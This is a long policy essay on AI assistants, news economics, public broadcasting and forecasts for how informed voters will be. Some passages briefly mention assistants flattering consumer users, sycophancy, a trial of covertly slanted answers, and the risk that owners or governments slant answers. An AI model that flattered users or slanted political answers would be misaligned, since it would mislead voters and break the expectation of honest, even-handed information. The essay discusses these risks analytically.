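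The law largely leaves out AI assistants. Its definition of a search service excludes services that rely solely or primarily on large language models, but includes search engines that use them to summarise results. Google therefore owes the charge on search advertising even when an AI Overview answers the question, while OpenAI owes nothing on advertising in ChatGPT. If people move from search engines to assistants, the advertising revenue on which the charge is based will move to assistants too.

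### Licences that AI companies have signed

AI companies have mostly paid large publishers. In 2024 News Corp signed a licensing deal with OpenAI that its own *Wall Street Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 *The Washington Post* also signed with OpenAI, and *The New York Times* agreed to license its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Molitorisz and Attard suggest that AI companies may have signed such deals to avoid a bargaining code that would cover them.

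Marketplaces could in principle reach more publishers, since nobody has to negotiate each contract. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and Amazon let websites set the price AI crawlers pay for access. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, announced in February 2026, pays publishers according to how much an AI product uses their work. Its first partners included the Associated Press, Condé Nast and the USA TODAY Company, all of them large.

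Lawsuits have produced bigger sums, but not for news. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, about $3,000 per book for roughly 500,000 books. The case was about Anthropic's use of pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission under US copyright law. A newspaper can't infer much from this about the price of its articles, and copyright doesn't protect the facts in them.

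Small-town newspapers have the weakest bargaining position. Negotiating with one may cost an AI company more than its articles are worth, since the company loses little by going without one newspaper among thousands. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that producers of information negotiate together, and want governments to clarify that competition law allows it. Australia has tried this on a modest scale, with Country Press Australia negotiating for about 160 newspapers and the Minderoo Foundation for 24 small and medium publishers. Joint bargaining could also help publishers leave AI Overviews together, which each has little reason to do on its own.

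But a group of publishers can only sell reporting that exists. Waldman (2025), in *How to Solve AI's Community News Problem*, argues that AI companies should also subsidise reporters to rebuild local newsrooms, because their products can't answer local questions without local news. He calculates that a $10 billion endowment from OpenAI's non-profit arm would yield $450 million a year. The argument from self-interest is weaker for a commercial company, because its competitors could benefit without paying. If OpenAI paid for a reporter in Ohio, Google's assistant could also use the facts she published, so each company would prefer that another one paid.

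### Britain's opt-out

Britain has so far concentrated on giving publishers control over their work. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority designated Google as having "strategic market status", which allows the authority to set rules for that company alone. According to Interface's *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), the authority began consulting in January 2026 on requirements that Google get publishers' permission to use their content, rank that content fairly in AI Overviews, and credit its sources properly. The authority postponed deciding whether Google must also pay publishers. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 that covers payment, but complex cases of this kind can take up to five years.

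Google has let sites opt out of AI Overviews since 31 August 2026, but hardly any seem to have done so. Agarwal and Sen argue that leaving may not bring visitors back, because an Overview without the publisher's work would still appear at the top of the page and stop people from clicking. They add that being absent from Overviews might harm a site's ordinary ranking in the long run, if Google's systems come to treat the two as related.

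For the same reason, they doubt that a fee for each citation would be enough. A visit can turn a casual reader into a subscriber and helps a newspaper learn what its readers want, and a citation fee does neither. They suggest that regulators also consider page design, for example by requiring more prominent links to sources. Unlike the opt-out, such rules could help a newspaper whatever its competitors decide.

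### Paying for each fact in an answer

If AI companies pay for use, someone has to decide whose work an answer used. Mobius and colleagues propose a method for doing this in an October 2026 working paper. Several of them work at Microsoft, which would be a buyer in such a market.

Their unit of payment is the "block", a single fact or comment, such as "the council approved the stadium contract on Tuesday". A language model splits every article into blocks as soon as the search index finds it, then merges blocks that mean the same thing. The index records which publishers carried each block and when. An assistant cites the blocks it uses in an answer, and the index shows whom to pay.

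The simplest rule divides each block's value equally among all publishers that carried it. If an answer uses *n* blocks, a publisher's share of the payment is

share = (1 / *n*) × sum over its blocks of (1 / number of publishers carrying the block)

Mobius and colleagues compare this with a rule that pays only the first publisher of each block, and with one that pays publishers for being indispensable. Under the indispensability rule, publishers hypothetically arrive in random order, and whoever supplies the last missing block gets the whole payment, because the answer is assumed to be worth nothing until then. Each publisher's share is its average payment over all possible orders, which economists call a Shapley value.

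Suppose an assistant answers a question about a stadium contract, and the AI company pays 12 cents for the answer. The answer uses four blocks, worth 3 cents each.

| Block | Published first by | Also carried by |
|---|---|---|
| The city paid $3 million too much | *Courier* | *Herald*, *Digest* |
| The mayor's brother owns the builder | *Courier* | *Herald*, *Digest* |
| The state auditor has opened an inquiry | *Herald* | *Digest* |
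| A commentator calls for the mayor to resign | *Digest* | nobody |

The *Courier* is the local newspaper that investigated the contract, the *Herald* is a big-city newspaper, and the *Digest* is a website that rewrites other outlets' stories and adds comment. They would receive:

| Rule | *Courier* | *Herald* | *Digest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 cents | 3.5 cents | 6.5 cents |
| First to publish | 6 cents | 3 cents | 3 cents |
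| Indispensable | 0 cents | 0 cents | 12 cents |

Under equal shares, the *Digest* earns more than three times as much as the *Courier*, which uncovered the scandal. The *Courier* has to split the value of its two facts three ways because the other publishers copied them, but nobody copied the *Digest*'s comment, so the *Digest* keeps its full value. Under the indispensability rule, the *Digest* receives all the money, because it has all four blocks and no answer is complete without its comment. The rule that pays the first publisher is the only one that rewards the *Courier* for its investigation.

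Mobius and colleagues tested the rules on 1,974 real searches about the war between Iran and the United States in the summer of 2026. On average, 35 publishers carried each news block that the answers cited, while fewer than six carried each comment. Established news organisations with large newsrooms received 42% of the money under equal shares and 46% to 50% when only the first publisher was paid. One such organisation's share of all payments rose from 0.62% to 4.70% because many others had repeated its facts.

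The index has to cover all the articles collected, not just those an assistant retrieved for one answer. Among the retrieved articles, an average block appeared to have only 1.23 publishers. An AI company that checked only those articles would hardly ever see that a fact had been copied, and all three rules would produce almost the same payments.

Paying only the first publisher has drawbacks too. More than a third of the publishers whose blocks appeared in answers earned nothing, so they would have little reason to take part. The rule also depends on knowing when each article appeared, and many web pages give only a date. One specialised website rose from 95th place to fourth, probably because of how its publication times were recorded. Even when the times are accurate, the first to publish isn't always the first to find out. A website that rewrote the *Courier*'s story and posted it before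 the index reached the original could take the credit.

None of the rules takes into account whether a block is true. Mobius and colleagues also don't address how much AI companies should pay in total or model how publishers would respond. For local reporting, the level of payment may matter more than the rule. If the *Courier* spent $50,000 on its investigation and earned 6 cents an answer, it would need about 830,000 answers to recover the cost. In a city of 50,000 adults, that is nearly 17 questions about the contract per adult. The invented 12 cents is also generous, given that OpenAI's advertising revenue is less than a dollar a year for each weekly user.

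Payment by use therefore favours subjects that interest many people, as a profit-seeking newspaper does in Prat and Strömberg's model. It also pays nothing for deterrence, which is one of the most useful things a newspaper provides. If a mayor keeps contracts honest because a reporter attends every council meeting, there is no scandal for anyone to ask an assistant about. Australia's headcount formula would pay for that reporter whether or not anyone asked.

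### The case against compulsory payment

Canada's experience shows that a company may drop news rather than pay for it. Australia's approach is to charge the company even if it drops news, which removes the financial reward for doing so. But a company that pays the charge can still remove news, so publishers could receive the money while readers lose access, as Canadian readers did. Molitorisz and Attard raise the possibility of combining a levy with a duty to carry news.

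An AI company could drop a publisher less visibly than Meta did. Suzgun and colleagues' test with BBC articles showed that an assistant can often get the same facts from other websites. If a law made some sources expensive, an assistant could rely on free ones, and few users would notice. Original local reporting is harder to replace this way until someone else rewrites it.

Critics also object that most of the money goes to companies that were already large. The estimated payments to News Corp, Nine, Seven West and the ABC total A$142 million a year, or roughly four-fifths of what Google paid. One reply is that large companies employ most of the journalists, and another is that smaller ones gained more for their size. *News feeds are no longer free* (Nguyen and Keefe, 2024) studied share prices as the code took shape and found that large media firms gained more in dollars but less in percentage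 terms than small and medium ones. The study covers only listed companies, so it provides little evidence about country weeklies. Giving small publishers extra weight, as the 2026 formula does, deals with the problem more directly than bargaining does.

Dependence on the payer is harder to fix. The 2024 job cuts followed one company's decision not to renew its contracts. Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing could likewise leave publishers financially dependent on Google. A newspaper in that position might also hesitate to investigate Google. American newspapers covered car recalls less when the manufacturer advertised more with them, and a technology company that chooses which publishers to pay has similar influence.

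A levy shared out by formula makes publishers less dependent on technology companies, because no company decides which newspaper gets the money, but it makes them depend on the government instead. In Australia, the minister can change the formula's weights for different kinds of publisher by regulation, and newspapers also have to report on that minister.

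## Public broadcasters and publicly paid reporters

Australia's levy moves money from technology companies to private publishers. The public can also pay for news directly, as British households do through the television licence fee that funds the BBC. According to O'Mahen (2015), this might produce better-informed voters because a subsidised broadcaster has less need to compete with entertainment channels for advertising and so can give more time to public affairs.

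### Do viewers of public television know more?

People tend to know more about public affairs in countries with strong public broadcasters. In 2009 James Curran and colleagues compared Denmark, Finland, Britain and the United States and found that where public broadcasting was stronger, the media carried more hard news and people knew more about it. But Denmark also differs from the United States in its schools, incomes and party system, so comparing countries can't show that public broadcasting is the cause.

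*Auntie Knows Best?* (Soroka, Andrew and colleagues, 2012) instead compared people within the same country. It used online surveys from 2010, with roughly 750 to 1,200 respondents in each of six countries, that asked 10 to 16 questions about recent news, such as what office Angela Merkel held. It matched people who watched the public broadcaster's news at least five days a week with people who watched it less but were similar in age, education, interest in news and use of other media. It did the same for commercial television news. The table gives the estimated effect of regular viewing, in standard deviations of knowledge.

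| Country | Public broadcaster | Commercial television |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Japan | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Britain | 0.31 | −0.30 |
| Canada | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| South Korea | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Italy | −0.11 | 0.14 |

The public broadcaster's effect is statistically significant in the first four countries. In Norway it is large enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 68th percentile. In Italy and South Korea, regular viewers of public television knew no more than anyone else.

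The British result for ITV, the main commercial channel, is a reason for caution about the method, because watching the news should not make people know less. Soroka and colleagues suggest that ITV may distract viewers from better sources, but also that people who know little may choose ITV. If differences between audiences can produce a gap of −0.30 even after matching, they could also produce much of the BBC's 0.31.

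Panel studies, which question the same people more than once, are a better test. Soroka and colleagues cite two. One found no evidence that public television news in Norway informed people better than commercial news, although Norway has the largest effect in the table. The other found that public broadcasting in Denmark and the Netherlands improved knowledge of the European Union in some circumstances. In an earlier study of Sweden, Prat and Strömberg found that people who started watching a new commercial channel's news in the early 1990s learned more about politics than those who did not. Adding a commercial rival to a public monopoly can therefore increase what some viewers learn.

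There are very few natural experiments on public broadcasting. Rune Sørensen studied Norway in the 1960s, when state television reached some areas years before others, and found that television raised turnout. In the United States, Gentzkow found that commercial television lowered turnout. The contrast suggests that programming matters more than the technology, though the two countries also differed in what people read and heard before television arrived. There is even less evidence of this quality on press subsidies.

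### Money and independence

Soroka and colleagues found that public broadcasters' advantage over commercial news was larger where they got more of their income from public funds, had bigger audiences and had stronger legal protection from government interference. That protection was weakest in Italy and strongest in Norway and Britain.

Six countries are too few for a statistical test to confirm this pattern. The conditions also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Britain's Channel 4 offers a small clue about funding, because it is publicly owned but gets most of its money from advertising. The estimated effect of watching its news was 0.08, between those of the BBC and ITV, but only 141 people in the sample watched it regularly, and the figure could be due to chance.

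Laws do little to protect public broadcasters if politicians can withdraw their funding. The US Congress used to approve money for public broadcasting two years in advance, partly to shield broadcasters from political anger about particular programmes. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of NPR and PBS, which he accused of bias, and in July Congress took back about $1.1 billion that it had already approved. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had passed most of this money to local stations, announced in August that it would close. NPR had other income and kept going, but many small rural stations depended much more on the grant.

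Inflation can do similar damage more slowly. The licence fee brought the BBC £3.66 billion in 2023–24, according to the Public Interest News Foundation's *Strengthening Local Journalism* (2025). Income from the fee had not risen since 2012–13, which left the BBC about £1 billion a year worse off in real terms. Across Europe, funding for public broadcasters has fallen 10.9% in real terms since 2014.

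A well-funded public broadcaster may also take readers from local newspapers. The BBC's share of the online audience for local news rose from 26% in 2022 to 38% at the start of 2024, according to *Amplify*, a plan for local media from Britain's culture department (DCMS). The *Review of local media in the UK* (2024), by the communications regulator Ofcom, tested whether this growth drew readers away from newspapers by checking whether their page views fell most where the BBC added the most local stories. It found no significant evidence of this, and newspapers' page views were already falling before the BBC expanded. Ofcom accepts that the BBC may have made the fall worse in some places.

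### Reporters whom the BBC pays and newspapers employ

The BBC also pays for reporters in other newsrooms. Its Local Democracy Reporting Service, which began in 2017, pays the salaries of 165 journalists who work for local news companies and report on councils and other public services. Between them, they cover 317 councils. More than 200 partner organisations with about 1,100 outlets can use their stories free of charge through a shared portal. Partners must have been in business for at least a year and meet journalistic standards.

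The BBC committed up to £8 million a year to its partnership with local news organisations, which includes 165 reporters, data journalism and a video library. Even if all the money went to the reporters, it would be about £48,000 each, and 0.2% of licence fee income in total.

The scheme's 165 posts also replace less than 3% of the jobs lost at the three largest local newspaper publishers, which employed about 9,000 journalists in 2007 and 3,000 in 2022. But the BBC is paying for the kind of work that a publisher short of money would probably drop.

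Sharing the stories brings them to more readers. The reporters produced about half a million stories in the first eight years, or 1,200 a week. The News Media Association's *Local News Partnership ‘A Great Success’ Which Delivers ‘Real Value’* (2020) reports that partners were publishing over 3,200 a week, which suggests that a typical story appeared in two or three places. In the model *s* = *m* × *q*, each extra outlet that prints a council story raises *q* for its own readers at almost no cost.

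New Zealand has copied the idea on a smaller scale. Its public broadcaster runs a service with 16 reporters, whose work gets more than 1.1 million page views a month, according to RNZ's *What is Local Democracy Reporting?*

### What the evaluations found

DCMS credits the reporters with revealing failures at Nottingham's hospitals that led to the deaths or serious injury of dozens of babies, and alleged corruption at Hillingdon Council in London. These examples show that the scheme can produce important stories, but not how often it does so or whether it makes councils behave better.

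The BBC reviewed the scheme in 2020, and Ofcom calls that review thorough. Since then, the BBC's annual reports have mostly given the number of stories the scheme has produced. That number is a poor measure of scrutiny, and a high count may even be a bad sign. Half a million stories in eight years is about 380 a year per reporter, or nearly two every working day, which leaves little time for investigations.

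Some of the stories have little to do with democracy. The Public Interest News Foundation describes complaints that editors send the reporters to cover fires and review restaurants, and that some stories repeat press releases. The foundation supports small independent publishers, which compete for the same contracts, but some of the reporters made the same complaint at a meeting of their union in 2024.

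Independent publishers won only 8.5 of the 165 posts in the latest round, while the three largest companies got 143. Applicants had to describe their training plans, staff policies and environmental targets in detail, which is easier for a company with a personnel department than for independent publishers, which average 1.9 full-time staff. However, big publishers' websites have more readers. The case for more independent hosts is stronger if they would send reporters to meetings that the large companies miss, but nobody has measured whether they would.

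The best British evidence on local news and councils is *Local news provision and local public service performance*, a study by Alma Economics published by the UK government. In 30 interviews with journalists, editors and council officials, many interviewees called the BBC's scheme crucial. About half the officials said that local news makes councils more open and accountable. The officials had little to gain from praising journalists, so their answers are more convincing than the journalists'.

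The study's statistical analysis compared up to 289 English councils on 35 measures, from waste collection to social care, and found that those with more local news outlets did not perform better. This does not test the BBC's scheme, because the researchers counted outlets, not reporters or stories. The scheme may even have hidden a difference, since a council with no local newspaper still has a BBC-funded reporter assigned to it. A better test would compare councils that have a reporter to themselves with similar councils that share one.

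### Keeping councils away from the money

In July 2025 Hillingdon Council told the website MyLondon that its press office and councillors would not deal with the reporter who covered the council, because it thought the coverage was politically biased. This could make the reporter's work harder, but the council could not threaten the reporter's salary, which the BBC funded.

Newspapers that rely on councils for income have less protection. By law, councils must announce planning applications and some other decisions in printed local newspapers. Ofcom cites estimates that these notices cost between £28 million and £46 million a year, and says many people now regard the spending as a subsidy. A newspaper that needs the money has a reason to stay on good terms with the council.

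Grants from central government fall in between. In November 2026 ministers awarded up to £125,000 each to 50 local news providers, according to DCMS's *Government backs local journalism with £6 million funding* (2026). A town council can't take such a grant away, so the grant should do little to discourage reporting on the council. The grant would be a greater risk for a publisher that investigates ministers.

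The BBC's scheme also depends on national politicians. Heawood, in *Indie News Providers react to Local Democracy Reporting Service contracts announcement*, reports that the latest contracts last two and a half years. The BBC's charter, which sets out its duties, expires on 31 December 2027, and the government is negotiating the next one. DCMS says it wants to guarantee this kind of reporting for the next charter period, but it has not committed significant additional money.

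### Public reporting in the age of assistants

A BBC-funded reporter's salary does not depend on visits to a website, so it does not fall when readers turn to AI assistants instead. In the earlier example, assistants raised *m* to 50%, but the informed share stayed at 20% because newspapers lost revenue. If public money had kept *q* at 50%, the share would have risen to 25%.

There is also a good economic case for giving publicly funded reporting to every assistant. Households have already paid for the reporting, and serving one more reader costs almost nothing, so charging for access would only keep some people from using it. The shared portal is open only to approved news organisations, though assistants can find many of the stories on partners' websites. Ofcom suggests letting vetted organisations such as universities use the portal. An open licence would go further by letting anyone,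 including AI companies, reuse the stories.

An open licence would also have drawbacks. Local newspapers host these reporters partly because council stories attract readers, and they would have less reason to host them if an assistant gave away the same stories. The BBC could lose credit for its work, which matters because its income depends on public support. The Public Interest News Foundation says that even now, some large publishers don't consistently name the BBC-funded reporter. A licence could require assistants to name the reporter and link to the host newspaper, but few people click such links in Google's AI Overviews.

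Payments from AI companies might also go to the wrong organisation. The Public Interest News Foundation says some large publishers put these stories on their own websites before sharing them. If AI companies paid whoever published a fact first, one of the rules that Mobius and colleagues tested, those publishers would collect money for reporting that the BBC had funded.

If many AI assistants repeat a BBC-funded reporter's account of a council meeting, they are still relying on a single source, and any mistake in it would spread to all of them. Public money is therefore better used to guarantee a minimum level of coverage than to replace competing newsrooms.

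So far, public broadcasters have mostly tried to control how AI companies use their work. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, which represents them, joined newspaper publishers in asking AI companies to get permission before using news, recognise its value fairly and show clearly where it came from. The same year, the BBC threatened to sue Perplexity unless it stopped using BBC content, deleted what it held and offered compensation. The British government prefers to let the market develop licences, although its culture department, DCMS, says it may later consider a law on crawlers.

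These demands are reasonable for a broadcaster that sells some of its programmes and wants assistants to report its journalism accurately, but they are in some tension with its duty to inform everyone. Assistants could usually find the BBC's facts on other websites despite its block on crawlers. But if only one reporter has covered a piece of council news, an effective block would leave users with no answer.

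Governments and non-profit organisations could also build their own assistants. BallotBot and Stanford's VoteMate are research projects that cover elections rather than provide continuous news. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the open language model Apertus in September 2025, but a public assistant would also need a search system and a supply of local reporting.

A publicly funded assistant would also need users. Public broadcasters reached people with little interest in politics partly because the news came between popular programmes, and Soroka and colleagues found the largest gains in knowledge where these broadcasters had large audiences. An assistant that answered only civic questions would mostly attract people who already wanted to ask them. For now, spending public money on reporting that ChatGPT and Gemini can use would probably inform more voters than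 spending it on a competing assistant.

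## Forecasts for political information under commercial AI assistants

Public schemes such as the BBC's pay for only a small share of local reporters. What voters learn about politics over the next few years will therefore depend mostly on what AI companies and publishers find profitable. Published forecasts differ, partly because they cover different steps in how news of an event reaches voters.

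### The case that accuracy pays

The journalist Eric Levitz argues in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) that AI companies have a financial reason to be accurate that social media companies lack. YouTube earns money from attention, which a conspiracy theory can hold as well as the truth can. AI companies sell to businesses such as law firms, which won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong. Levitz thinks it is hard for a company to sell accurate models to law firms and flatter everyone else without damaging the product that businesses buy.

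He draws on the philosopher Dan Williams, who thinks AI models return influence to experts, and on the journalist Dylan Matthews. In *Pro-social media*, Matthews calls AI a "converging" medium, like American television when three networks supplied most of the news. Social media shows each user a different feed, whereas a chatbot gives much the same answer to everyone who asks the same question without adding context.

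Levitz cites a study of more than 1.6 million fact-check requests on X, in which Grok and Perplexity agreed in most cases and rarely disagreed strongly. Grok also agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other, but that result came from Grok's developer interface, not the version people use on X.

The argument is strongest for subjects that businesses also ask about. A bank that needs a correct account of a new tax law helps pay for the voter's correct answer, but few large customers need to know what a school board in Ohio decided. The forecast would be less credible if consumer assistants became less accurate than those businesses buy, or if users with different political histories began to get different facts. Matthews says sycophancy is the main reason for his own doubts.

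### The case that little changes

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to reinforce people's habits more than it transforms them. They think most people will keep following little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce at scale. They expect larger effects where AI lets groups with few resources produce and monitor content, and where governments that control AI development build their own version of events into it. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, gives similar reasons for expecting limited effects, including the difficulty of reaching people who already have too much to read and watch.

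The trial in which eight weeks of covert slant barely moved opinions supports this view. But the forecast is mainly about what people see and believe. A town can lose its council reporter without residents changing their habits, so reporting could decline even if the forecast is right about audiences. The forecast would be wrong about audiences if many people with little interest in news began asking assistants about politics and then did better on tests of political knowledge.

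### The case that assistants erode their sources

In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, a better assistant can leave people less informed. People's knowledge jumps at once because the assistant helps them use existing reporting, but it can fall later as publishers produce less.

The decline can reinforce itself, because reporting costs more where little is already known. If nobody has covered a town's council for five years, a new reporter must first find out who the contractors are. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, if the stock of information falls low enough, new reporting no longer keeps up with what goes out of date, and the stock shrinks towards nothing. They call this an information collapse. Even a temporary loss of reporters could therefore do permanent damage.

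This could happen even if Levitz is right about accuracy. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe assistants' current errors as a natural brake, because people who can't fully trust an assistant still visit publishers. If competition makes assistants more accurate, that brake weakens. They suggest, without modelling it, that a monopoly AI company might restrain itself to protect its future supply of news, while competing companies might not.

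Matt Pearce, a former *Los Angeles Times* reporter, makes the same argument in *Who really pays to produce information?* He cites a Canadian study by Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen, who asked four assistants about particular news articles. The answers covered enough of the original reporting to replace it in 54% to 81% of cases, but named the outlet in the text in only 1% to 16%. When the researchers named the outlet and asked for citations, the rate rose to between 74% and 97%. The assistants can evidently give credit, so how often they do is largely up to the companies that design them.

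AI can also make information cheaper to produce. *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) models both this saving and the loss of visitors, which have opposing effects. The erosion forecast would look wrong if, by about 2030, newspapers that once got many readers from Google had cut no more reporters than similar newspapers that got few.

### How many visits publishers might lose

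A rough estimate of the loss from AI Overviews needs only three numbers:

visits lost = share of visits from search × share of searches showing an AI answer × 0.398

The last number is the fall in clicks when an Overview appears. Agarwal and Sen put it at 38% in their April draft and 39.8% in their later account of the experiment. The other two numbers vary widely between sources.

PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* reports that Google Search supplied 5.8% of page views in February 2026 at sites tracked by the analytics company Chartbeat. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* gives 19.03% for July 2025, but that figure includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people see without searching.

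*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found Overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, compared with 42% of searches in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. Half of the trending searches were about sport and few were questions, though questions triggered an Overview 64.7% of the time. The 42% is probably the better guide to how often Overviews appear, because it comes from people's ordinary searches.

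| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of page views from search | 5.8% | 19.0% |
| Share of searches with an Overview | 13.7% | 42% |
| Fall in clicks when one appears | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| Page views lost | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Page views lost, including further clicks on the site | 0.5% | 5.4% |

The last row includes the other pages that people open after arriving from Google. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that about 41% of page views on news sites come from another page of the same site. The other 59% are arrivals, so each arrival produces about 1 / 0.59, or 1.7, page views. The calculation assumes that visitors from search open as many pages, on average, as other visitors.

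It also assumes that Overviews reduce clicks as much for news sites as for other sites, and as much on phones as on desktop computers. The high case treats Discover readers as if they had searched, which overstates the loss. However, *The Rise of AI Search* found AI answers on 67% of its sampled American searches in 2025. Using that share would raise the high case to 8.6%, but it is probably too high for ordinary searches because the sample drew partly on a collection of questions.

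The two cases imply that Overviews cut visits from search by 5% and 17%. Actual losses have been larger. Page views from Google Search fell by 34% at Chartbeat's sites between December 2024 and December 2025. *US publishers see traffic boost for breaking news from Google Discover* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a 42% fall at 64 publishers since Overviews launched, and *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) describes a similar loss at one large publisher. The formula leaves out people who now ask ChatGPT instead of Google. Changes in Google's ranking and the lack of a US presidential election in 2025 may also have contributed.

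Publishers expect the decline to continue. In the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*, 280 media leaders forecast a 43% fall in visits from search over three years. A site as dependent on search as the one in the high case would then lose about 14% of its page views. Chatbots don't make up for the loss, since they still supply less than 1% of page views at Chartbeat's sites.

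### From visits to reporters

Suppose a newspaper has $4 million in revenue and gets 22% of it from digital advertising, the industry's share in 2022. If advertising revenue falls in line with page views, Overviews alone would cost the newspaper about $5,000 a year in the low case and $47,000 in the high case. Even the high case is less than the cost of one reporter, assuming $70,000 a year. The decline that media leaders forecast would cost the newspaper $122,000, nearly the cost of two reporters. At their present scale, Overviews are a much smaller threat than the loss of classified advertising was.

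This step is the least certain in the estimate because nobody has measured how many reporters a newspaper cuts for each dollar it loses. The Craigslist study could not measure this because it had no financial accounts for individual newspapers. An owner might cut printing costs or raise subscription prices instead of cutting reporters. The estimate also leaves out people who would have subscribed if they had visited the newspaper's site.

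Because newspapers cut whole jobs, a small loss may change nothing for years and then end all coverage of the council at once. A newspaper that barely breaks even might close over a loss of $47,000. Small newspapers are also losing a larger share of their search visits than large ones. Chartbeat reports that search visits fell 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, a group that probably includes many local newspapers, and 22% at sites with more than 100,000.

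### Why the gain comes first

To compare the benefits of assistants with these losses, imagine a city of 50,000 adults where 13% ask an assistant about a ballot measure. That is the share of British voters who used a chatbot for political information before the 2024 election. If the assistant makes each of these 6,500 people 13 percentage points more likely to find the right answer, as the purpose-built chatbot in California did on harder questions, about 845 more people will find it.

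Suppose also that 40% of adults read the local newspaper and half of them come across its reports on the council, so 10,000 people are informed. The newspaper loses visitors on the scale the media leaders expect and cuts two reporters over four years. The chance that a reader comes across council news then falls steadily from 50% to 45%.

| Years after assistants arrive | Informed by the assistant | No longer informed by the newspaper | Net change |
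|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 845 | 250 | +595 |
| 2 | 845 | 500 | +345 |
| 3 | 845 | 750 | +95 |
| 4 | 845 | 1,000 | −155 |

The fourth year's result depends entirely on the invented numbers. The gain would be close to zero if these people would otherwise have used a search engine, which did as well as chatbots in the British trial. It would be larger if they would otherwise not have looked at all. Knowing what a ballot measure does also differs in value from knowing that the mayor padded a contract.

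The order of events is more reliable than the totals. An assistant helps people on the day they use it, while the job losses after Craigslist's arrival built up over four years. A study of this city after one year would find a clear benefit and might end before most of the job losses occurred.

The gain is also easier to see than the loss. A user knows she got an answer, and a researcher can test what she learned, but nobody notices a story that no reporter wrote. If she asks about the council, the assistant may still answer from a press release or an old article.

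Every city can benefit, but the loss is largest where one newspaper does most of the reporting. AI search may add to this imbalance. *The Rise of AI Search* found that AI search links to the thousand most visited websites more often than ordinary search does, and to smaller websites less often.

### National politics

The forecasts below run to about 2030, and the percentages are rough judgements.

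Assistants' answers about national politics will probably be at least as accurate as what people would find by searching (about 80% confidence), if several national newsrooms keep reporting and AI companies still earn most of their money from customers who need accuracy. National stories have many sources, and journalists quickly correct well-known falsehoods.

Google has also been cautious with politics. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on only 7.5% of trending political searches. *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google showed live results and news articles instead of Overviews. Clicks to publishers rose eightfold on Election Day because their links appeared about 3.3 times as often and the share of appearances that led to a click rose 2.4 times, from 2.6% to 6.3%. The higher click rate may partly reflect what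 people searched for that day rather than the absence of Overviews.

The main risk to this forecast is pressure from an owner or a government, which could slant answers without making them false. An annual audit can check the forecast by asking assistants the same questions from new accounts and from accounts with left-wing and right-wing histories. If the answers increasingly differ between these accounts, assistants are no longer giving people a shared picture of politics.

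### Local politics

If news sites keep losing visits from search and no new money replaces the lost revenue, places with a single newspaper will probably have less original reporting on local government than they do now, and assistants will have less to tell people there. The decline is about 75% likely, but it is only about 50% likely that AI will have caused a substantial part of it.

Local newspapers were in trouble before AI Overviews existed. Northwestern's Local News Initiative found in 2025 that 250 counties were at high risk of becoming news deserts over the next decade, according to a summary by Claremont McKenna College. More than 300 local news outlets have started in five years, but most are in metropolitan areas. The counties to watch are the 1,524 that have only one source of local news, according to PRSA's *As Newspapers Close, News Deserts Expand, Report Finds* (2025).

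The best indicator would be the number of original stories about local government that newspapers in these counties publish each year, with newspapers that depended heavily on Google in 2024 compared to those that did not. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that publishers have had better data since 1 December 2026, when Google began showing site owners how many clicks they get from these two features. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) compared two periods and found that sites appeared more often in Google's AI search features, but that at most sites a smaller share of those appearances led to a click. He notes that the data can't show how many visits AI has displaced.

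If a levy or a public scheme pays for enough local reporters to keep coverage at its present level, people in these places will probably be better informed than they are now (about 65% confidence), because assistants would bring the same amount of reporting to more people.

### People with little interest in news

If assistants still provide political information only when asked, people with little interest in news will probably know little more about politics than they do today (about 65% confidence). In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 7% of people who were not very interested in news used chatbots for it weekly.

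However, *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* reports that people with a weaker sense of duty to stay informed were more likely to use generative AI for political information. This is only a correlation, and these people may still be interested in politics, since someone can enjoy arguing about it without feeling obliged to follow it. But assistants might reach some people whom newspapers did not.

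The odds would improve to about even if assistants began to offer political information unasked, such as that the polls open tomorrow and what is on the ballot, because people would then come across politics while doing something else. The indicators to watch are whether the 7% figure rises and whether more people in that group can name their mayor or state legislator.
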